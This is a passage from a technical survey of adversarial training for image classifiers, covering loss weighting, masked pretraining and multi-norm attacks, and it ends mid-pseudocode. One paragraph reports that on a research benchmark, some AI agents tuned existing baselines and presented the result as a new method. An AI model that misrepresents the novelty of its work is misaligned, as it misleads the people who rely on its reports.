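All pixels in a 32 × 32 block share the same δ₃₂, and all pixels in a 16 × 16 block share the same δ₁₆, while δ₁ varies from pixel to pixel. Each δ can be at most 6/255. A large block can therefore become lighter or darker by up to 120/255, but fine detail changes by only 6/255, so the object stays recognisable.

The table shows results for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Corruption error is the error on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. The last column is accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

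| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.92% | 52.46% | 38.24% |
| Pyramid attack, no dropout on attacked images | 79.43% | 54.70% | 52.34% |
| Pyramid attack, matched dropout | 81.71% | 44.99% | 47.66% |

Without dropout on the attacked images, the pyramid attack made the network slightly worse than ordinary training on both clean and corrupted images, but with matched dropout it was better on both. On renditions, matched dropout did worse than leaving dropout off the attacked images, so matching isn't best for every kind of unfamiliar image. The comparison shows that the attacked images need dropout, but not that the two masks have to be identical, because no run used dropout with different masks in the two passes.

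Training with a five-step pyramid attack takes about seven times the computation of ordinary training. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, reduced this to about twice by learning a single pattern for the whole dataset, similar to the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues. Each weight update also produces the gradients needed to update the pattern, without extra computation. On a small transformer, training time fell from 88.9 to 26.6 hours, and clean accuracy was 80.28%, compared with 80.10% for the five-step attack and 79.85% for ordinary training. The accuracy gain was larger, about two points, when training used few other image edits.

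### Masked pretraining

Masks can also be used in pretraining, before adversarial training begins. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) describes masked image modelling, in which an encoder processes a masked image and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original, without needing labels. Researchers then discard the decoder, add a classification layer to the encoder and train it further.

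Xu and colleagues add an attack to this pretraining. They hide 75% of the patches and perturb the visible ones with a single gradient step that raises the reconstruction error. The decoder must still reproduce the clean image, so the encoder learns to discard the perturbation. A small penalty also discourages statistical dependence between the attacked image and the encoder's output. Part of their argument for the penalty assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image, but the attack is computed separately for each image, so the experiments are better evidence for the penalty than the argument is.

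They built the method in steps on ImageNet with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. AutoPGD is a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size.

| Pretraining | Adversarial training afterwards | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-step PGD, 100 epochs | 66.02% | 31.40% |
| Ordinary classification | 1-step PGD, 100 epochs | 67.04% | 33.70% |
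| Masked, clean images | 1-step PGD, 100 epochs | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| Masked, with attack and penalty | 1-step PGD, 100 epochs | 71.02% | 37.22% |
| Masked, with attack and penalty | 2-step AutoPGD, 100 epochs | 68.78% | 42.86% |
| Masked, with attack and penalty | 2-step AutoPGD, 300 epochs | 71.00% | 46.10% |

Masked pretraining on clean images adds 4.2 points, and the attack and penalty add another 1.6. The largest gains come afterwards, from a stronger attack and a longer run. Masked pretraining also contributes more than the attack and penalty on CIFAR-10, where ViT-S reached 26.17% when trained adversarially from scratch, 50.49% after masked pretraining on clean images and 53.18% after the full method.

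The advantage shrinks on architectures that are already easier to train. For ViT-B on ImageNet, the method reached 54.28%, against 50.30% for an earlier recipe with the same attack and number of epochs. When both used convolutions to process the patches first, the figures were 55.08% and 54.66%. For a large Swin transformer, they were 59.68% and 59.56%, but the pretrained network needed only 100 epochs of adversarial training instead of 300.

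Pretraining gives almost no protection by itself. After 50 epochs of ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images, the pretrained ViT-S had 95.95% clean accuracy and 0.28% accuracy under PGD. The robustness comes from adversarial training, and pretraining gives the model a better starting point for it.

Dropping patches also saves a lot of computation, because a transformer can leave out hidden patches instead of processing black squares. With 49 of 196 patches left, an attention layer compares a sixteenth as many pairs. In Xu and colleagues' timings for ViT-S on ImageNet, 800 epochs of pretraining took 61 hours on four GPUs, while 300 epochs of ten-step adversarial training took 188, so each pretraining epoch took about an eighth as long. They also describe an earlier method, AGAT, which saves computation during adversarial training itself. After every layer, it discards the patches that receive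 the least attention. Convolutional networks benefit less, because they operate on a complete grid and need special sparse convolutions to skip the gaps.

### Tests on corrupted and occluded images

On ImageNet-C, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy over the earlier adversarial training recipe from 45.62% to 48.78% for ViT-S and from 53.69% to 57.07% for ViT-B. Clean accuracy also rose by about two points for both models, which probably explains part of the gain. The universal pyramid pattern lowered the corruption error of Chiang and colleagues' transformer by 1.2 points.

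These are the threats that each study's main experiments covered:

| Study | What the mask hides | Attacks | Corruptions | Missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues (cutout) | Part of the image | L∞ | No | No |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Part of the image | L∞, L2 | No | No |
| Mo and colleagues | Perturbation, gradient | L∞ | No | No |
| Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues | Input features | L∞ | No | No |
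| Herrmann and colleagues | Units and layers | None | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Patches, in pretraining | L∞, L2 | Yes | No |

The last column is surprising because cutout and masked pretraining both hide large parts of the image. CutMix fills the hole with another object, so it doesn't prepare a network for empty regions. Masked pretraining does leave gaps, but the adversarial training that follows uses complete images, and the network may lose any tolerance it had for missing regions.

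The nearest evidence on occlusion comes from training without PGD. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports on 50-layer residual networks fine-tuned on ImageNet images overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. A network trained at one opacity did only slightly worse when the opacity doubled, and clean accuracy across the fine-tuned networks stayed between 75% and 77%. Testing whether PGD training preserves this tolerance would require training the same network with and without cutout, then hiding patches at test time, as Naseer and colleagues did with ordinary networks.

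## Combining and weighting the clean, adversarial and masked losses

A classifier that has to withstand attacks as well as missing features can train on both. The simplest way is to compute a loss for each version of the input and add them up:

total = w_c · E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + w_a · E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ] + w_m · E[ ℓ(f(m ⊙ x), y) ]

The weights w_c, w_a and w_m set the importance of the clean, adversarial and masked losses. The expectation in the masked loss also averages over random masks. A corruption loss would be a fourth term, with c(x) in place of m ⊙ x. The ratios between the weights matter most because they determine which threat the classifier handles when it can't handle all of them.

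### Weighting, splitting and alternating

With weighted losses, every image goes through the network in all three versions before each update. Splitting the batch is cheaper. Each image gets only one version, which is clean with probability p_c, attacked with probability p_a and masked with probability p_m. The expected gradient is then

p_c · g_c + p_a · g_a + p_m · g_m

where g_c, g_a and g_m are the average gradients of the three losses. This equals the gradient of the weighted sum with the probabilities as weights, so in expectation the two schemes are the same, provided that the loss on each image depends on that image alone.

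Using a weighted sum of all three losses on every image takes more computation than splitting the batch among them. With a ten-step attack, an attacked image needs 11 forward and backward passes and a clean or masked image needs one, so the weighted sum takes 13 passes per image and an equal three-way split averages about 4.3. But the split gives a noisier gradient because each loss is averaged over fewer images. If each image is attacked with probability p_a = 0.1, a batch of 128 contains only about 13 attacked images.

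Training can also alternate between clean, attacked and masked batches. With a small learning rate, this gives nearly the same result as summing the losses. For example, the sum of the losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)² is smallest at θ = 0.5, and alternating steps with a learning rate of 0.1 eventually move θ back and forth between 0.47 and 0.53. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, breaks this equivalence because it shortens only the long gradients. If those come mostly from attacked batches, the adversarial loss gets less weight than the designer intended.

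Masking an input after attacking it gives the loss ℓ(f(m ⊙ (x + δ)), y), which trains the classifier to withstand an attack and a deletion together. This objective differs from the weighted sum, which trains it to withstand each one separately.

### Batch normalization

Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. The loss on an image then depends on the other images in the batch, so splitting the batch among clean, adversarial and masked images is no longer equivalent to weighting their losses.

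Suppose a channel averages 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked images, with a variance of 1 in both cases. If each version gets its own forward pass, batch normalization moves both averages to 0. In a batch that is half clean and half attacked, the mean is 0.5 and the variance 1.25, so the clean average becomes −0.45 and the attacked average 0.45. At test time, the layer switches to running averages of the statistics. With separate passes, the running mean is about 0.5, which the network never used for normalization during training, so the channel's values are shifted for every clean test image.

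*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie et al., 2019) introduced AdvProp, which gives attacked images their own normalization layers and shares all other parameters. At test time, the network uses the clean layers. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The method is better suited to improving clean accuracy than to defence, because in deployment no one knows which inputs have been attacked, and so which layers to use. Masked images also shift the statistics that normalization layers compute. Vision transformers mostly avoid this problem because they normalize each image separately.

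### Two classifiers with the same clean margin

A linear example shows why the ratio of the loss weights matters. An image has one strong feature with value 1 and twenty weak features with value 0.2 each, all evidence for the true class. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.3. Classifier A puts a weight of 4 on the strong feature and 0 on the weak ones. Classifier B puts 2 on the strong feature and 0.5 on each weak one. Each loss is the cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

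| Input | Margin of A | Loss of A | Margin of B | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Attacked | 2.8 | 0.059 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Strong feature deleted | 0 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Strong feature deleted, rest attacked | 0 | 0.693 | −1 | 1.313 |

If training masks the strong feature half the time, the masked loss is the average of the "complete" and "deleted" rows, which is 0.356 for A and 0.073 for B. A's loss is lower by 0.454 under attack, and B's is lower by 0.283 under masking. A therefore has the lower total only if

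w_a · 0.454 > w_m · 0.283

or in other words if the adversarial weight is more than about 0.62 of the masked weight. The clean weight makes no difference, because both classifiers have the same clean loss. Someone who looked only at clean accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

The conflict comes from the weak features. Under attack, each unit of weight on the strong feature still adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the margin, but each unit on a weak feature adds 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Relying on weak features therefore reduces the attacked margin, but it is the only way to keep any margin when the strong feature is missing.

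The threshold of 0.62 holds only for this radius. At a radius of 0.1, the weak features still help under attack, the attacked margins are 3.6 and 2.8, and the adversarial weight has to be almost nine times the masked weight for A to do better. A ratio tuned at one radius may be badly wrong at another.

The conflict also depends on the weights being limited in size. A third classifier with a weight of 8 on the strong feature and 1 on each weak one has a margin of 3.6 under attack and 4 after the deletion, so it beats A and B on both losses. In practice, weight decay and other training images with different features stop the weights from growing freely. No amount of growth helps if the deletion and the attack happen together, in which case the third classifier's margin is −2.

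### Weights in common use

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced adversarial training with the one-step FGSM attack and gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked half of the 32 images in each batch and gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so the attacked half had 23% of the total weight in the loss.

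TRADES replaces the adversarial cross-entropy with a penalty for changing the prediction. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k / p′_k) over the classes k, where p and p′ are the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked images. It is zero when the two predictions agree. The attack maximises the same divergence, and it needs a random start because the divergence has its minimum at δ = 0, where the gradient is zero. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, uses the recommended penalty weight of 6 for CIFAR-10.

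The KL penalty does not use the label. As *Robust Alignment* (2026) points out, if the classifier gets the clean image wrong, the penalty pulls the attacked prediction towards the same wrong answer. MART, a successor to TRADES, reduces this problem by multiplying the penalty by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class on the clean image. This factor changes gradually, although *Robust Alignment* describes MART as applying the penalty only to misclassified images. With the coefficient of 5 that *TASER* (2026) uses, the penalty's weight is 0.5 when p_y is 0.9 and 4 when p_y is 0.2. MART also trains directly on the attacked image with a boosted cross-entropy (BCE), which adds −ln(1 − q) to the usual loss, where q is the highest probability of any wrong class.

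The consistency term in AugMix compares the predictions for the original image and two blended versions of it. It measures their Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each prediction to their mean. In the table, CE is cross-entropy, and n_c and n_a are the numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Method | Loss | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | α · CE(p) + (1 − α) · CE(p′) | α = 0.5 |
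| Kurakin and colleagues | (Σ CE(p) + λ Σ CE(p′)) / (n_c + λ n_a) | λ = 0.3 |
| TRADES | CE(p) + β · KL(p ‖ p′) | β = 6 |
| MART | BCE(p′) + λ · (1 − p_y) · KL(p ‖ p′) | λ = 5 |
| AugMix | CE(p) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂) | λ = 12 |

These weights aren't comparable because they multiply different quantities. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean cross-entropy is 0.105, the attacked cross-entropy is 0.511, and the KL divergence is 0.226. The penalty then makes up 93% of the total TRADES loss of 1.46 but only 10% of the total MART loss of 1.14, although the two coefficients look almost the same.

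The JS divergence between the same two predictions is 0.063. When predictions are close, the JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so a JS weight of 24 would be roughly equivalent to a KL weight of 6.

The weight can also change during training. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses a TRADES-style loss with a small β at first and a larger one later, so the network learns the task before the robustness penalty dominates. Mo and colleagues' fading masks, which weaken the attack early in training, have a similar effect.

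A single setting of the weight can look good or bad depending on the test. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, trained networks on small medical images with β = 5 and an L∞ radius of 4/255. These are two of their five datasets, with accuracy averaged over classes:

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
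| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from nearly zero to between 57% and 74% across the five datasets. Corruption accuracy improved on all of them except chest X-rays for pneumonia. This is much better than the result on CIFAR-10-C, where Kireev and colleagues found that the usual attack radius slightly lowered corruption accuracy. Mouton and colleagues note that they didn't train any network on corrupted images, which might have closed much of the gap without an attack. They also tested only one value of β, so we can't tell whether a smaller penalty would have kept most of the gain and lost less clean accuracy.

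### M-TLAT

Few studies, if any, weight the clean, adversarial and masked losses separately and vary each weight. The closest studies combine two of the three losses or include masking in some other way.

In *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) add two cross-entropy losses with equal weight. The first is computed on pairs of images blended by MixUp, and the second on different blended pairs that a one-step attack has pushed towards a randomly chosen class. The attack's radius ε varies at random up to 0.025, and the label gives a share ε to the target class. With ε = 0.02, the label is 98% the original blended label and 2% the target class. They call the attack with this labelling TLAT and the whole method M-TLAT.

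The networks are 50-layer residual networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Their robustness score is accuracy on the altered images divided by clean accuracy. The occlusion is a grey square covering 7% to 32% of the picture, and both PGD attacks have a radius of 0.04, about 10/255.

| Training | Occlusion | Rotation | PGD | PGD towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
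| MixUp alone | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TLAT alone | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| M-TLAT | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

MixUp and TLAT complement each other on corruptions. TLAT alone lowered the score on fog from 0.48 to 0.15, and adding MixUp raised it to 0.59. TLAT also cut clean accuracy from 73.3% to 69.4%, while M-TLAT was slightly more accurate than standard training. TLAT's unusual labels seem to help as well, since clean accuracy was lower when the same targeted attack was used with only the true label (68.3%) or with ordinary label smoothing (67.1%), which spreads a little probability over all the classes.

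M-TLAT is much weaker as a defence. Its PGD score of 0.08 means that it classified only about 6% of all test images correctly under that attack. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the one-step attack used in training and expect training with a many-step attack to work better. M-TLAT also scored 1.00 against an L2 attack, which would mean that the attack did no damage, but given the PGD result, it seems more likely that the attack's 40 steps were too few. Adding MixUp improved the corruption scores but reduced the score against the targeted attack from 0.74 to 0.45.

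### AugRmixAT

*AugRmixAT* (2022) comes closest to the three-part objective. For each batch, it makes one copy with AugMix's blended edits and another with a ten-step attack at radius 0.031, about 8/255. It then mixes pairs of images within each copy, using the same pairs and the same mixing method throughout. The method is a random choice among MixUp, CutMix and two variants. With X for the mixed clean images, X₁ for the edited ones, X₂ for the attacked ones and Y for the mixed labels, the loss is

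CE(f(X), Y) + λ₁ · JS(f(X), f(X₁)) + λ₂ · JS(f(X), f(X₂))

The method has no masked loss. It trains the classifier on inputs with hidden regions by pasting patches during the mixing step, so a designer can't directly adjust how much weight this training gets.

These results are for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The corruption column gives accuracy averaged over 19 corruption types, and the occlusion column gives accuracy when a block of the image is set to zero.

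| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Corruptions | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1% | 0.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| CutMix | 96.9% | 1.6% | 71.0% | 91.0% |
| AugMix | 96.5% | 0.2% | 91.7% | 78.5% |
| PGD training | 87.1% | 51.1% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| *AugRmixAT*, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1 | 98.2% | 53.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| *AugRmixAT*, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 32 | 89.1% | 57.5% | 81.8% | 75.4% |

The row for PGD training shows that the conflict in the linear example also occurs in a real network. PGD training lowered accuracy on occluded images by 21 points, more than twice the drop in clean accuracy. CutMix greatly improved accuracy on occluded images but gave almost no improvement against PGD attacks.

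The PGD figure in the equal-weights row is doubtful, so the row is weak evidence that equal weights avoid the conflict. That network had 88.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 53.2% under a 20-step attack, a gap of 35 points, compared with 8 points for PGD training. Such a large gap suggests that the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the worst change, in which case a stronger attack could lower the 53.2% considerably. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the equal-weight network kept 42.8% accuracy after one step but 7.1% after 20, below the 12.6% from PGD training. The study didn't use AutoAttack.

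The sweep over both weights, with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, is the most useful part for anyone choosing weights. These are some of its ten settings:

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Corruptions | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 96.8% | 39.0% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 96.9% | 49.2% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 96.3% | 52.8% | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 94.3% | 52.6% | 87.6% | 85.9% |
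| 1 | 8 | 89.9% | 50.7% | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| 1 | 32 | 84.8% | 54.9% | 76.4% | 69.5% |

(Occlusion in this table averages two tests, one with zeroed blocks and one with blocks taken from other objects. In the second test, the true class only has to be among the top two answers.)

Raising λ₂ from 1 to 2 gained 3.6 points against PGD and lost about one point on occlusion. Raising it from 2 to 32 gained only another 2.1 points and lost 11.5 on clean images, 13 on corruptions and 19.5 on occlusion. The study recommends setting both weights to 1, but on these figures λ₂ = 2 looks better for anyone who cares about attacks.

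In the sweep, a JS weight of 32 corresponds to a KL weight of about 8, close to the usual TRADES setting, while a JS weight of 1 corresponds to about 0.25. The recommended setting is therefore very light adversarial training by ordinary standards. Networks trained with small λ₂ also have the largest gaps between one-step and 20-step accuracy, so their robust accuracy might fall further than that of the others under AutoAttack. That would make the trade-off steeper than the table shows.

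### Consistency under random masks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, combine clean training with masking but use no attack. Their classifier identifies eight types of radio jamming from a 40 × 40 image of the signal's frequencies over time, cut into 100 patches. Each training image goes through the network twice, once unaltered and once with random patches hidden and Gaussian noise added to the features. The loss is

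CE + 0.2 · ‖z₁ − z₂‖² + 0.2 · ‖p₁ − p₂‖²

where z₁ and z₂ are the internal features from the two passes and p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities. At test time the classifier uses only the unmasked pass. A second version of the method trains several randomly masked branches and adds up their predictions.

| Method | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 | 14/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 80.4% | 66.8% | 44.7% | 25.1% |
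| Feature denoising | 79.7% | 65.4% | 44.6% | 30.1% |
| Consistency loss | 80.6% | 69.1% | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Several masked branches | 79.9% | 73.6% | 62.3% | 52.4% |

Both versions did better than the earlier defences, with about the same clean accuracy. However, the attack was FGSM, which takes a single step, and a good score against it doesn't establish robustness to attacks with more steps. The comparison also leaves out a network trained with PGD, the obvious competitor. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that masking can replace the adversarial loss. The weight of 0.2 on the feature distance is specific to this network, because doubling the magnitude of the features makes the squared distance four times as large.

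Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, give a better test of what each masked term contributes. They trained a classifier to tell live faces from printed photographs, replayed videos and similar fakes, without using adversarial perturbations. They hid 30% of the image patches and added three terms to the clean cross-entropy: cross-entropy on the masked image (weight 0.5), a KL penalty between the clean and masked predictions (weight 0.1), and a loss for predicting the features of the hidden patches (weight 1).

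The error here is the average of the rates at which the classifier accepts fakes and rejects live faces, across four tests on datasets it wasn't trained on.

| Terms added to the clean loss | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None | 3.97% |
| Masked cross-entropy only | 4.85% |
| Consistency only | 5.33% |
| Feature prediction only | 4.98% |
| All except masked cross-entropy | 5.05% |
| All except consistency | 4.97% |
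| All except feature prediction | 3.99% |
| All three | 3.74% |

The loss terms seem to work only in combination. Adding masked cross-entropy alone to the clean loss raised the error by 0.9 points, yet removing it from the full method raised the error by 1.3 points. An ablation that only removes terms from the full method can therefore be misleading, because it doesn't show how each term performs alone.

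The full method's advantage over plain training is also small and uneven. The error fell from 4.17% to 2.50% on one of the four datasets, rose on two and stayed the same on the fourth. Yusuf and colleagues used labelled development images from the target dataset to choose which version of each network to keep, but someone facing an unfamiliar camera wouldn't have those images.

### Weights that adapt during training

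Several methods from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, set the loss weights automatically. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026), a benchmark of machine learning research tasks for AI agents, uses three of them as baselines for combining two kinds of class label on CIFAR-100. That task is unrelated to robustness, and the methods need some care when the losses represent threats.

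Uncertainty weighting learns a number s_k for each loss L_k and minimises

Σ ( e^(−s_k) · L_k + s_k )

For a fixed L_k, the best s_k makes the weight e^(−s_k) equal to 1/L_k. If the clean loss is 0.1 and the adversarial loss is 1, their weights become 10 and 1. Giving a larger loss less weight makes sense when it comes from noisy labels that no network could predict. But an adversarial loss is large because the attack is working, so reducing its weight would weaken the defence.

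Dynamic weight averaging (DWA) gives more weight to losses that have stopped falling. It computes the ratio of each loss to its value one epoch earlier and makes the weights proportional to e^(ratio/T), where T is often 2. If the clean loss has halved and the adversarial loss has dropped by 5%, the weights are 0.89 and 1.11. This favours the harder loss, but it would also give extra weight to a loss that can't fall any further.

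PCGrad changes the gradients instead of the weights. When the gradients g and h of two losses point in conflicting directions, so that g·h is negative, it removes the conflicting part of each before adding them. For g this means

g′ = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) · h

In the two-classifier example, lowering the adversarial loss moves the weights in the direction 0.7 for the strong feature and −0.1 for each weak one. Lowering the loss after a deletion moves them in the direction 0 for the strong feature and 0.2 for each weak one. If the two gradients have about these sizes, the plain sum is 0.7 and 0.1, while PCGrad gives 1.11 and 0.14, a step about 50% longer in almost the same direction. If the adversarial gradient is three times as large, the plain sum is 2.1 and −0.1, so the weak features lose weight and the classifier tolerates deletion less well. PCGrad instead gives 2.51 and 0.14, which lowers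 both losses.

With two losses, PCGrad prevents the larger gradient from undoing progress on the other loss, at least for small steps. It needs a separate backward pass for each loss. It also doesn't account for which threat matters more, so a designer who has good reason to prioritize attacks still has to set the weights.

### Training methods designed by AI agents

Lyu and colleagues also asked AI agents to design better adversarial training against L∞ attacks. The agents could study working code for PGD training, TRADES, MART, and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation. Adversarial weight perturbation briefly shifts the network's parameters in a harmful direction while computing the robust loss. The task covered four combinations of network and dataset, from a small network on MNIST to an 18-layer one on CIFAR-100. In the main experiments, an agent could run at most three tests before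 submitting.

Expert reviewers found that agents across the benchmark mostly recombined the baselines they were shown. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to search over settings and present the result as a new method. On a scale where the worst baseline for each measurement scores 0 and the best scores 50, the best human methods averaged 45.6 over the eight tasks on trustworthy learning. The five agents scored between 26.2 and 39.4, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The task also leaves out masks and corruptions, so an agent that did well on it would not have solved the three-part problem.

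### Choosing the weights

Tuning starts with validation data for every entry in the threat model. This data should include clean copies of one set of held-out images, attacked copies, copies with the expected pattern of missing features, and corrupted copies if the threat model includes corruptions. Each network needs its own attacked copies, made with a many-step attack. If attacks and missing features can occur together, the data should also include copies with both, because a network can pass each test separately and fail the combination, as the two-classifier example shows. The validation data should not include the corruptions used for the final test.

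Dividing each loss by its average over a short training run of a reference network puts the losses on a common scale and makes their weights easier to interpret. If the clean, adversarial and masked losses average 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4, equal weights without this scaling would make the adversarial loss two thirds of the total. The divisors should stay fixed, because updating them throughout training would have the same drawback as uncertainty weighting. Comparing the lengths of the gradients is also useful, because a large loss can have a small gradient.

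The next step is to make the weights sum to 1 and vary their ratios, so that changing a ratio doesn't also change the overall size of the updates or the relative strength of weight decay. The *AugRmixAT* sweep didn't fix the sum, and its total weight rose from 3 to 34. Steps of a factor of two are a reasonable start, for example with w_a/w_m at ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 and three values of w_c, which makes 15 runs on a small network. Runs with each weight at zero, and runs with only one added loss, can reveal terms that help only in combination. Every run should use early stopping on the validation copies.

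Plotting the results with one axis per threat, or as a set of two-way plots, makes it easier to find and drop settings that another setting beats on every measure. In the *AugRmixAT* sweep, λ₂ = 2 beats both 4 and 8 in all four columns, so those two can be dropped. Many of the remaining gaps are only a point or two and could reverse in a second training run, so it helps to repeat the finalists with different random seeds.

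The final choice depends on the application. Setting a minimum accuracy for each threat, then picking the network with the best clean accuracy among those that meet every minimum, is usually better than averaging the columns, because a high score on fog can hide a failure under attack. Minimums of 52% under PGD, 85% on corruptions and 85% on occlusion would leave λ₂ = 2 and 4 from that sweep, and 2 has the higher clean accuracy. If no setting meets all the minimums, a different ratio probably won't help, and the remedy is more data, a larger network or a narrower threat model. It helps to recheck a few neighbouring ratios at full size before the final training run, because a larger network may be able to learn features that a smaller one had to give up.

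## Training against several kinds of attack at once

A threat model can include several kinds of attack, but most adversarial training uses only one, usually L∞. The resulting robustness may not extend to other norms. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single Lp-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks of radius 8/255. Its accuracy was 48.1% under those attacks but 6.3% under L1 attacks of radius 12.

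Part of the explanation is the size of the changes each attack allows. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 length of 1.74, as worked out earlier, and an L1 length of 8/255 × 3,072 = 96.4. These lengths are 3.5 times the usual L2 test radius of 0.5 and eight times the usual L1 radius of 12. But an L1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, which no L∞ attack at 8/255 can do.

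| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Four pixels turned from black to white | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| One value moved by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Usual test radius | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |

Each of the three changes is within the limit for at least one norm but over the limit for another, so none of the three balls contains the other two.

Different attacks also require different weights to resist them. Against a linear classifier, an L∞ attack of radius ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. An L1 attack of radius ε does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the margin by ε · max|w_i|. Resisting L∞ attacks therefore requires a small sum of absolute weights, while resisting L1 attacks only requires the largest absolute weight to be small. Classifier A from the last section, with a single weight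 of 4, keeps a margin of 2.8 under an L∞ attack of radius 0.3 but 0 under an L1 attack of radius 1. Classifier B, which spreads its weight over 21 features, keeps margins of 0.4 and 2 under the same two attacks.

### A case where two attacks conflict completely

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) constructs data on which no classifier can resist attacks under both norms. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals yη plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is only 0.03, but the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

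An L1 attack of radius 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but it can change the sum of the weak features, typically 300, by at most 2. An L∞ attack of radius 2η, here 0.06, can't flip x₀, but it can move the typical sum from 300 to −300.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's average error over these two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. If the L1 attack reverses x₀ in positive examples and the L∞ attack raises the weak features of negative examples by 2η, both classes end up with the same distribution, in which x₀ is −1 with probability p₀ and the weak features average +η. The more often a classifier is right about these positive examples, the more often it is therefore wrong about the negative ones.

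The result depends on the radii as well as the data. If the L∞ radius were 0.015 instead of 0.06, a classifier that used only the weak features would still be right 93% of the time under the L∞ attack and almost always under the L1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh note that such data are much simpler than real data.

On CIFAR-10 they found a milder conflict, at an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 7.8. A network trained only against L∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against L1 attacks reached 66.2% under those. Without any conflict, one network could in principle resist both attacks on 66.2% of images, but their best network did so on 61.1%.

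### Ways to combine the attacks

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training procedures that run a separate attack for every norm on each image. The average strategy (AVG) trains on all the resulting images, and the maximum strategy (MAX) trains only on the one with the highest loss. If the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks produce losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 1.5, AVG lowers their average, 0.67, while MAX lowers only the L1 loss of 1.5.

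Multi steepest descent (MSD), which Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merges the attacks instead. At every step it tries one move for each norm and keeps the most harmful:

```
δ ← 0
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
    δ_∞ ← δ + α_∞ · sign(g), projected onto the L∞ ball
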